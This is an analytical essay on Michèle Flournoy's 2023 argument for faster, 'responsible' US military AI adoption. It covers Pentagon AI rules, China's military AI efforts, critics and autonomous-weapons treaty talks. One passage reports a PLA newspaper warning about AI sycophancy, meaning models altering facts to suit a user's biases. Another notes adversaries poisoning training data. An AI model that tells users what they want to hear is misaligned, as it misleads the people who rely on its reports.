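# Michèle Flournoy's "AI Is Already at War" and the case for faster US military AI

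## Who is Michèle Flournoy, and what was the essay answering?

*AI Is Already at War* is an essay by Michèle Flournoy, a former policy chief of the US Department of Defense, on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared on October 24, 2023, in the November/December issue of the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Flournoy argues that the Pentagon must speed up its adoption of "responsible AI" or risk losing its military superiority to China.

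Adoption means putting AI into routine use across a force, rather than inventing it or running a trial. Responsible AI is the Defense Department's name for AI that meets the department's own ethical principles. Flournoy wants both at once, and much of the essay lists what the department and Congress would have to change to get them. Military AI, as Flournoy describes it, includes aircraft maintenance, budgeting and sifting intelligence as well as drones and targeting.

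Flournoy was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy under President Barack Obama from February 2009 to February 2012. According to Georgetown University's profile *The Honorable Michèle Flournoy*, in that role she was the defense secretary's principal adviser on national security and defense policy and oversaw military plans and operations. She also co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that she once ran and now chairs, and WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm where she is managing partner. In the fall of 2020, some observers considered her a frontrunner for defense secretary if Joe Biden won the presidency, but Biden chose Lloyd Austin. She wrote the essay from outside government, and she notes in it that she has advised two of the companies whose products she describes.

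### The 2020 report on testing

Flournoy had made a narrower version of the case three years earlier. On October 5, 2020, WestExec released *Building Trust through Testing*, which she wrote with Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser in the Obama White House, and Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at the firm. The paper covers what the Pentagon calls test, evaluation, validation and verification, which means checking, before and during use, that a system does what its makers intended in the conditions it will meet.

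The Pentagon has long had a large organization for testing, but Flournoy argued that it did not suit AI. She repeated this complaint at a webinar of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A system that learns from data can be brittle, meaning that it performs well in the conditions it was trained for and fails when they change. Suitable data may be scarce, and the AI is often only one part of a larger, more complicated system. In remarks that CSET reported, Flournoy also said that "the adversary gets a vote" and that adversaries will try to poison the data or make the system malfunction. She therefore wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to invest in red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weak points.

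*Building Trust Through Testing*, by Flournoy, Chefitz and Haines, argued that sound testing increases trust in AI systems, which in turn speeds up their deployment. This view of testing as a step toward adoption connects the report to the later essay. ITEA's *ONLINE Issues* (2020), a guide to the journal of a professional association for testers, lists 11 recommendations from the report, including joint research with industry and universities and a framework that fits the amount of testing to the risk. A FedScoop article that CSET republished also mentions a cross-functional team reporting to the office of the deputy secretary of defense, and new budget powers from Congress so that the department could buy testing tools from private firms.

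The argument holds only if the testing is quick. Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same webinar that people inside the department feared testing would become a "bottleneck", and Flournoy shared the concern. Haines left open whether high standards could promote innovation "as opposed to stifling it through the process". Both issues remained in 2023.

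### The debate of 2023

By the time Flournoy returned to the subject, the argument about AI had spread well beyond the defense world. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

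This request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The letter expressly ruled out a pause on AI development in general and did not mention armed forces or weapons. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The institute had supported arms control for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in a separate campaign.

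The institute also answered the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up. It argued that six months is too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system nobody can control. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because six months was the minimum in the letter, and the institute conceded in the same document that the governance measures it wanted would take longer. Someone worried about China could reasonably ask what would happen if the pause went past six months.

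The Pentagon replied on May 24, 2023, at the GEOINT Symposium, an intelligence-industry conference in St. Louis. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, rejected calls for "taking a knee for six months". He said neither the Defense Department nor the intelligence community would do so, because a pause risked handing leadership in AI to China or Russia. He added that the United States and its allies could gain the advantage "correctly with our democratic values".

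Strictly speaking, the letter's signatories had not asked the Pentagon to do what Sherman refused to do. Demarest cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, the federal watchdog, of at least 685 AI projects at the department in early 2021. None of those projects, as they then stood, could have needed a model more powerful than GPT-4, which came out two years later. A pause at the frontier labs would have affected the Pentagon mainly by delaying models it might want later. Still, the exchange led officials to discuss the matter as a choice between pausing and competing with China, and Flournoy opens her essay with the same choice.

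On May 30, six days after Sherman spoke, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It did not call for a pause or any other measure, which probably made it easier to sign. Signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Flournoy cites the statement as a warning from the heads of "almost every major U.S. AI lab". The "almost" is needed because Meta's leaders had not signed, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

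In June 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, published an article presenting the Pentagon as a careful user of AI. Three researchers at Flournoy's own think tank responded in a set of comments from CNAS (2023). One of them, Michael Depp, found it "interesting" that the department would go on a "charm offensive" over something that took up less than 1 percent of the defense budget, and was glad that it had thought about ethics before integrating AI in earnest. Flournoy was therefore writing about a Pentagon that had a good deal of AI policy but was not yet using much AI for its size.

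### The rules already in force

The oldest part of the responsible AI policy that Flournoy relies on is a set of five ethical principles, which Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020, during the first Trump administration. An advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had recommended them after 15 months of consultation. They apply to combat and non-combat uses alike. As the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* sets them out, they come to this:

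- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was made, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
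- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

The principles set no numerical limits on how much bias is too much or how reliable a system has to be before a unit may use it. They are department policy, not statute, so a later secretary can change them. Esper saw no conflict between the principles and speed, and said in the same announcement that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI". When Flournoy urged combining the two in 2023, that had been the official position for more than three years, and she objected to how little had come of it.

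Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and revised on January 25, 2023, sets separate, stricter rules for autonomy in weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile sent to hunt for any tank of a given type would be autonomous.

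The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and deactivate it. Anyone who uses it must comply with the law of war, and any AI in it must conform to the five principles.

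Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, all three must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Flournoy used to hold the policy post, but she left it nine months before the first version of the directive came out.

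The main exemption from this review is for systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. One that selects people as its targets is not covered by the exemptions for lethal systems, so it would need the senior review, but the officials could approve it. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against them, objected that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and acquiring them. It also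 complained that the Pentagon had not used the revision to clarify what "appropriate levels" of judgment means.

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 original and was director of studies at CNAS when the revision appeared. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) found that the revision tightened some requirements and loosened others. It added a limit on the area in which a weapon may operate and guidance on which modifications require an approved weapon to be reviewed again. But testing no longer has to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected, only to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The Pentagon also widened the exemptions, so that a supervised defensive weapon no longer needs people stationed beside it who could shut it down by hand.

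The directive also does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover much of what Flournoy describes as already under way, such as predicting repairs, planning budgets and searching through imagery. The five principles are the main guidance for those uses, and someone has to turn them into tests that a program can pass or fail.

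That job fell largely to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 by merging several bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Pinelis had worked. The office promotes the use of data and AI across the department, but it also helps define what counts as safe enough. Under the 2023 directive, it issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, advises the secretary on the subject, and helps write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, which were by then almost three years old. In October 2023, Flournoy called the office's creation "an important milestone" but wrote that Congress had yet to give it the resources to do its work. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carried the announcement of the office's new name on November 13, 2026, using the present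 leadership's name for the department.

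## What does the essay argue, and does each step hold?

Flournoy's case goes well beyond money for one office. Flournoy does not number her points, but they form a chain of five steps:

1. Nobody can stop AI progress, because the mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the skills, and both curiosity and profit drive the work.
2. Trying to stop it would be a mistake, because China is working to overtake the United States, above all in military uses.
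3. The first military to use AI at scale will gain "exponential advances" in the speed of its decisions, the resilience of its networks and its control of drone swarms.
4. The United States leads in AI research but is slow to put AI into service.
5. Soldiers, lawmakers and the public will accept faster adoption only if they trust the systems, so guardrails are a condition of speed.

The essay's argument depends mostly on its claim about the advantage the first military to adopt AI would gain. If that advantage were small or brief, the United States would lose little by delaying for more testing, and the Pentagon's slowness would be less alarming.

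### Stopping AI and restricting its uses

Flournoy's reasons for calling AI progress unstoppable all concern research and development. They are good reasons to doubt that a government could keep the knowledge from spreading. But a state has to decide on a military use, pay for it and train people to carry it out, and governments can forbid that use while the science stays freely available. They banned chemical weapons, for example, and universities still teach chemistry.

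Later in the essay, Flournoy takes positions that make sense only if it is possible to limit what armed forces do with AI. She approves of keeping AI out of nuclear command, wants talks with China like the arms control talks of the Cold War, and proposes penalties for states that break agreed norms. Scharre takes a similar position. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he called a global ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but thought that narrower limits might be achievable, such as human control over nuclear weapons and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

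Her list of what drives AI also leaves out computing power, which is at least one choke point for progress. Leading models need large numbers of advanced chips. Scharre sees a "massive advantage" for the United States there because their makers rely on American technology, which lets Washington restrict exports of the chips.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes how developers get around that choke point with distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In 2023 Stanford researchers used this method to build a model for $600 that followed instructions about as well as one that had cost $82,000 to train. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers training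 domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This supports Flournoy's view that AI spreads whatever governments do. It also complicates her conclusion, because distillation depends on having a stronger model to learn from. American labs that advance the frontier give Chinese developers something better to copy, and a pause at those labs would slow the copying too.

### China's military AI and its obstacles

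Whether stopping would be a mistake depends largely on what China is doing. In 2023 Flournoy could say little more than that China was investing heavily in surveillance, target identification and drone swarms. The public evidence is now much better. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to help commanders choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was running many quick experiments.

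A request shows what the PLA wants rather than what it has. The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. The requests also qualify Flournoy's claim that China's policy of "civil-military fusion" lets the PLA draw on Chinese companies "whenever it likes". The policy exists, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) treats civilian AI as an important source of the PLA's new capabilities. But the PLA published these requests to attract bids, especially from firms that had not worked with it before, so it has to look for suppliers much as the Pentagon does.

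In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the same researchers write that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of radars (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) add in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that the PLA could struggle to hit targets it has not planned for. They also point to its dual command by officers and political commissars, and to corruption that includes falsified training certificates. They looked for weaknesses because most other work on the PLA dwells on its strengths, and they still call China a formidable challenge. They expect any military, including the American one, to face serious trouble in a war between major powers.

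The PLA hopes that AI will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, as Probasco and colleagues found. Meanwhile, it is losing senior officers. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counts five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 as gone by January 2026. An army in this position has more reason to rely on software and fewer people able to notice when it is wrong. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the PLA's own newspaper warned about part of this problem, models that alter facts to suit a user's biases.

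Flournoy also says that China "may not be bound by the same ethical constraints" on fully autonomous weapons. Official Chinese writing is more mixed. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's newspaper and found that the number giving commanders final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim takes this as an institutional commitment rather than proof of sincerity, and nobody can tell from a newspaper what a commander would do in a losing battle. The evidence supports Flournoy's claim that China "may" not be bound, but probably not a stronger claim.

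Flournoy is largely right that the PLA would keep adopting AI if the United States stopped. The evidence that China is about to pull ahead is weaker. Stopping is also only one alternative to accelerating. A country can adopt AI more slowly, or adopt some uses and refuse others, as people who think racing is itself dangerous tend to propose.

### The first-adopter advantage and Taiwan

Flournoy compares the first adopter's gains to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison works only if an early lead helps the adopter extend that lead. Her list of benefits (faster decisions, better information, networks that survive attack, control of swarms) describes what a military gains by adopting AI. She does not explain why the gap should keep widening, and she gives no rate or measurement.

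Flournoy's most concrete case is a war over Taiwan. China would fight close to home and could mass its forces easily, while the United States would send fewer units over long distances. Flournoy wants to add large numbers of cheap unmanned systems to the American fighters, bombers, ships and submarines. AI would let one person direct many of them. A fighter pilot could send a swarm to confuse or overwhelm Chinese air defenses, and a submarine commander could send undersea vehicles to scout a defended area or hunt for mines. If China jammed American communications, AI could reroute information between sensors, commanders and weapons. She points to Replicator, a Pentagon program that promised to field thousands of small autonomous systems within two years.

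Much of the gain in this example comes from using many cheap systems, which China can also do. Bresnick and colleagues found the PLA asking for large quantities of small, cheap drones, which it would launch from much nearer. They expect technological advantages in this contest to be "hard won but ultimately short-lived", although they too want the United States to move faster. Flournoy says only that unmanned systems could "compensate somewhat" for the distance, which is a decent reason to buy them but falls well short of exponential advances.

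A modest advantage could still matter. Scharre thinks the danger over Taiwan would come if Xi believed technology had given China enough of an edge to get away with an invasion. On this view, the United States needs to prevent that belief but does not need a runaway lead. Scharre told Rodriguez, the interviewer, that AI makes this harder in one respect, because a government can count its rival's ships and tanks but has no good way to tell whose swarming algorithm is better without a fight.

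A more basic doubt is whether armed forces can adopt AI the way companies have. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that today's AI automates prediction in the statistical sense, filling in missing information from stored information. Prediction is useful only with good data and human judgment about what to predict and how to act on it. A weather model can give the chance of rain, for example, but you still have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Commercial AI works where firms have good data and have settled what they want. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standardized maps and a long record of earlier trips, and everyone agrees on what a good trip is. These conditions are harder to meet in war, where the enemy hides and deceives, each conflict differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about its aims.

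Lindsay, a scholar of international security, then tests war against eight conditions for successful automation that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 2017. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback and a task that does not change quickly. War fails nearly all of them. The condition about stability is a problem for Flournoy's argument, because if AI speeds up fighting, the battlefield will change faster and systems trained on past fighting will suit it less well.

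Part of the list is dated. One condition is that the task doesn't require long chains of reasoning or wide background knowledge, and current models handle both far better than 2017 models did. But a more capable model does not by itself provide data about a weapon the enemy has kept secret, or make people agree on what a war is for.

Lindsay expects military AI to do best in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, where the work resembles civilian work. Flournoy reports that similar uses are already under way. But her first-adopter claim depends on uses that involve making decisions in combat, and Lindsay is doubtful about those.

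Scharre agrees with Flournoy that adoption matters most, and calls the rivalry with China "a contest of adoption" rather than an arms race. But he also says that "what matters most is not actually getting the technology first". Militaries gain from working out how to use a tank or an airplane, and the same is true of AI. *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, also puts deploying AI ahead of inventing it. Flournoy's wording is similar, since her winner is the military that first "masters" the organization and use of AI, but she puts more weight on being early. If skill in using AI decides who wins, a military that adopts it early but badly can lose to one that adopts it later and is better prepared. That supports Flournoy's proposals on training and procurement more than her warnings about time.

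### A lag behind whom?

Flournoy's contrast between American research and American adoption still holds, though the research lead has shrunk. Elbaum cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which shows the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the "Arena" leaderboard falling from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. He considers the lead in models essential to American military strength. Scharre thinks it matters very little because he estimates that the US military is five to 10 years behind the frontier in adopting AI. A lead of six to 12 months at the labs would be gone before a force that far behind could use it.

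Scharre's estimate, though, compares the Pentagon with American AI companies, not with the PLA. An earlier CSET study of 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 found that many defense experts worried the PLA was behind the US military. In 2026 Bresnick and colleagues still credited the US military with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. Scharre says it is not clear which side is better at adopting AI. Flournoy shows that the Pentagon is slow, but this threatens American superiority only if the PLA adopts AI faster.

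Flournoy's last step, that trust lets the military adopt AI faster, develops the argument of her 2020 report on testing. She now adds that if the public does not believe the Pentagon uses AI responsibly, the first serious failure in battle will make soldiers distrust it, and lawmakers will probably suspend or prohibit it. This is plausible, but she gives no example, and some cases suggest otherwise. Scharre mentions the Patriot air defense system, which the US Army kept after it was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. He also notes that people often trust automation too much, as in fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. A military that overrates its AI could adopt it quickly without adequate guardrails, at least for a while. Flournoy also makes a better argument for guardrails, that faulty systems could kill American troops or civilians, which holds whether or not guardrails speed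 up adoption.

### What Flournoy recommends

Most of her proposals concern the Pentagon's ability to build, buy and use AI:

- Build shared infrastructure, including cloud services, common data standards, validated data sets and testing tools, so that developers across the department can make and check AI systems on the same footing.
- Create a digital corps modeled on the Army Medical Corps, a part-time digital reserve, and a digital service academy that offers a free college education in return for at least five years in government. The existing military academies would teach the basics of AI.
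- Train specialist buyers, the "Green Berets of the acquisition force", and promote them for delivering commercial technology quickly. Instead of spending years on detailed requirements, they would state a problem and some common standards and let companies compete to solve it.
- Give the department more freedom to move money from failing projects to promising ones, with notice to Congress.
- Give the CDAO bridge funding to carry successful pilots across the "valley of death", the gap before a prototype becomes a funded program. A tool that emerges in 2023 should not have to wait for the 2025 budget.
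- Reform visas. Flournoy notes that the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, selected fewer than 15 percent of eligible registrations.

To make military AI safer, Flournoy wants vendors to disclose where their training data comes from and to meet strict standards of data protection and cybersecurity. She wants the Pentagon to spend more on safety research and say openly what it will and will not use AI to do. She also wants it to make sure that its models are explainable, which she defines as "fully understood by its users and developers", without stifling innovation. She does not say whether the Pentagon should use the most capable model if nobody fully understands it. The incentives she proposes are also lopsided, since her specialist buyers would earn promotion by moving fast but the people who test what they buy would get no similar reward.

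Flournoy wants the United States to hold talks with China and agree on a common position with its allies. She argues that countries that agree on norms for AI should threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international forums, prosecution and, in extreme cases, military action. She doesn't say who would decide that a violation had occurred, and a violation would be hard to establish when the evidence is inside a weapon's software.

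The proposals on staff, money and procurement do not depend on the first-adopter claim. Even if the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI slowly and carefully, it would need people who understand AI and data good enough to test it with.

### Three factual claims

The essay opens with a special operations team practicing a raid "in 2002". A soldier tosses a small drone, designed by Shield AI, through a window, and it flies through the building on its own and shows the commander which rooms are occupied. The date cannot be right, because Fortune (2025) and the defense publisher Janes both trace Shield AI's start to 2015. Janes adds that the company began with small drones for clearing buildings. The year 2002 also appears in the extract from the essay on the website of Flournoy's own think tank. It may be a misprint for 2022, though that is a guess. Flournoy also says troops have used the drone in real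 operations. Shield AI told S&P Global the same, but that is the company's own account. With a date after 2015, the story describes a fairly new product rather than one with two decades of use behind it.

Flournoy also writes that the Pentagon has "forbidden the use of AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems". The actual policy was narrower. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the department committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This guarantees people a role but does not exclude AI from warning, planning or communications. Flournoy's essay gives an example. At Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, AI from Rhombus Power, a company she has advised, helps warn officials about the movement of nuclear-armed missiles. Such warnings inform the president's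 decision, and nuclear command and control is usually taken to include them.

The distinction matters because AI can do harm well before anyone gives an order. Scharre recalls VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system that collected signs of a coming American surprise attack. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports, so they filled it with bogus data. Requiring a person to make the final decision does not prevent a false warning from misleading that person.

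Flournoy says that AI "helped analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance", but she names no system and cites no source. Scharre credits the same warning to better intelligence and satellite imagery, and does not mention AI as a cause. Analysts may well have used AI to sort the images, as Flournoy reports they do daily, so AI could have helped in that sense. It is harder to believe that a model forecast the invasion itself because, as Scharre points out, nobody knows what the training data for a surprise attack would look like, and there is no good way to check how accurate such a forecast is.

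## What do those who would slow or restrict military AI reply?

No critic appears to have published a rebuttal that names Flournoy's essay, but some answered its argument at a private meeting in the US Senate on December 6, 2023. Flournoy submitted the essay as her written statement for that meeting, which was the last of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with three other senators to prepare for AI legislation.

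### The Senate forum

Most of the 21 participants in the Senate forum were on Flournoy's side. Ten, including the heads of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, worked for technology or defense companies, their investors or their trade association. Two came from civil-liberties groups and one from a union. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) called the forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine, and reported that participants spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI or on the dangers of doing so. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) lists three points of consensus, none of them about safeguards: American leadership in AI helps national security, keeping that lead requires "robust investments", and China is the only country that can compete.

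The civil-liberties groups objected to exemptions for security agencies. A 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI exempted the intelligence agencies and excused the Defense Department from listing its uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 left "national security systems" to a separate memorandum. Toomey (2023), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, called this a "two-tiered approach". The ACLU wanted security agencies to follow the rules that a draft White House memorandum set for civilian agencies. They would have to publish an inventory of AI uses that affect people's rights or safety, assess each use before it began, and reduce the risks they found. They could depart from these rules only for specific uses, and would have to justify each exception publicly. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, the statement of the Brennan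 Center for Justice at New York University, made much the same request and also called for an independent body to oversee AI's effects on privacy and civil liberties.

Both groups took their examples from surveillance, watchlists and border control, so they did not address most of Flournoy's case about a war with China. But one example concerns human judgment, a safeguard the Pentagon relies on heavily. Patel describes an FBI facial recognition system that returns up to 50 possible matches for an agent to review. The bureau tested, in one scenario, how often the system found a person who was in its database. It did not test how often the system picked out the wrong person, because it reasoned that a system cannot produce a false positive if it only generates leads for a human to review. The Pentagon's ethical principles require testing but do not specify which errors to measure, and a military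 office could reason the same way about a list of possible targets.

Flournoy and the groups both want openness, but she would leave it to the department, while they want binding rules. Shield AI, the drone company she once advised, asked for less regulation. In *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, Tseng (2023) suggested that Congress include "appropriate regulatory waivers for AI used for national security".

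Matthew Biggs heads the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, a union that represents 90,000 workers, many of them in defense. In *Statement of Matthew Biggs*, Biggs (2023) warned that the Pentagon permanently loses technical skills when it hands the work to contractors. He also criticized the H-1B visa program, which Flournoy wants to expand, for holding down wages. At the forum, when company representatives asked the government to "make big bets on AI", Biggs objected to the cost. He told Miller he had answered that "we shouldn't be willy nilly throwing billions of dollars out the window".

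Flournoy used the same phrase in her own interview with Miller's outlet, Tech Policy Press: "Nobody's talking about adopting [AI] willy nilly." She said the participants had discussed how to scale up as quickly as they responsibly could. This answers a worry about haste, but Biggs was asking who would check the spending. In "AI Is Already at War," Flournoy proposes giving the Pentagon more freedom to move money between AI projects, which makes his question more pressing.

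### Racing and testing

Scharre, at Flournoy's own think tank, makes a more developed objection. In *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that believing there is an AI race is more dangerous for a country than losing ground to its rivals, because that belief could lead all of them to rush unsafe systems into service. Flournoy, writing in the same magazine four years later, warned mainly about falling behind.

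In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that military competition in AI is a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, a state that tries to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both can end up worse off. Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in military spending, by one definition more than 10 percent a year. AI took up about 0.7 percent of the US defense budget in 2020.

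If one side lets machines make decisions faster, the other has to automate too, and the fighting could become so fast that neither side's leaders can follow what their forces are doing or call a halt. Stock markets had a similar problem with high-speed trading. Regulators introduced circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator could do this for two armies at war.

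It could also happen if a military skips tests to field a system before its rival does. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre adds that a slow bureaucracy does not prevent such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

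Flournoy could accept nearly all of this. Scharre urges the Pentagon to follow the recommendations of her 2020 report on testing and says the United States should keep adopting AI. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for CNAS, he calls for both faster adoption and human control. He considers it a "fallacy" that ethics policies hold adoption back, and blames bureaucracy, procurement and military culture. Flournoy made a similar argument in 2023.

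Scharre and Flournoy differ most over language. Scharre advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", because a rival who believes in one may cut corners. Flournoy writes of a "race for technological supremacy" and says that "time is of the essence". But Scharre does not show that such talk has changed how any country tests its AI, and the pressure on the Osprey came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. The Osprey is better evidence against Flournoy's proposal to promote procurement officers for delivering technology quickly, which would put the same kind of domestic pressure on testers.

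### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a treaty accept that armies will use AI but want to ban some uses. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others, with limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the demand for "meaningful human control over the use of force". The coalition Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want a binding treaty. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets officials decide for each weapon that a small human role is enough.

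The campaign has wide support. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed a resolution at the UN General Assembly in October 2026, about as many as the 166 that voted for one in December 2024. These resolutions are not binding. The talks that could produce a treaty are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text that an expert group adopted in September as a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

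The convention's members met in November to decide whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. They have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes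 the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

Supporters of Flournoy's approach could take this as confirmation. She prefers norms agreed among like-minded countries, along with direct talks with China. Talks with China have produced one result since she wrote. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took far less time than the Geneva process and involved the country Flournoy worries about most. But it is very narrow and does not address AI that feeds false warnings to the person deciding. The two leaders also signed no treaty and set up no inspections.

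The other agreement Flournoy points to, an ethics agreement for AI that 193 countries approved in November 2021, is weaker still. She calls its approval "a valuable first step." It is a nonbinding recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which the United States did not belong to when the agreement was approved.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks without Russia or the United States, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on countries outside it, but it probably wouldn't restrain the armies that would fight over Taiwan. Binding rules may still be workable despite the failure in Geneva, which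 shows only that two powerful governments do not want them now. They look unrealistic partly because the United States opposes them.

### Language models in simulated crises

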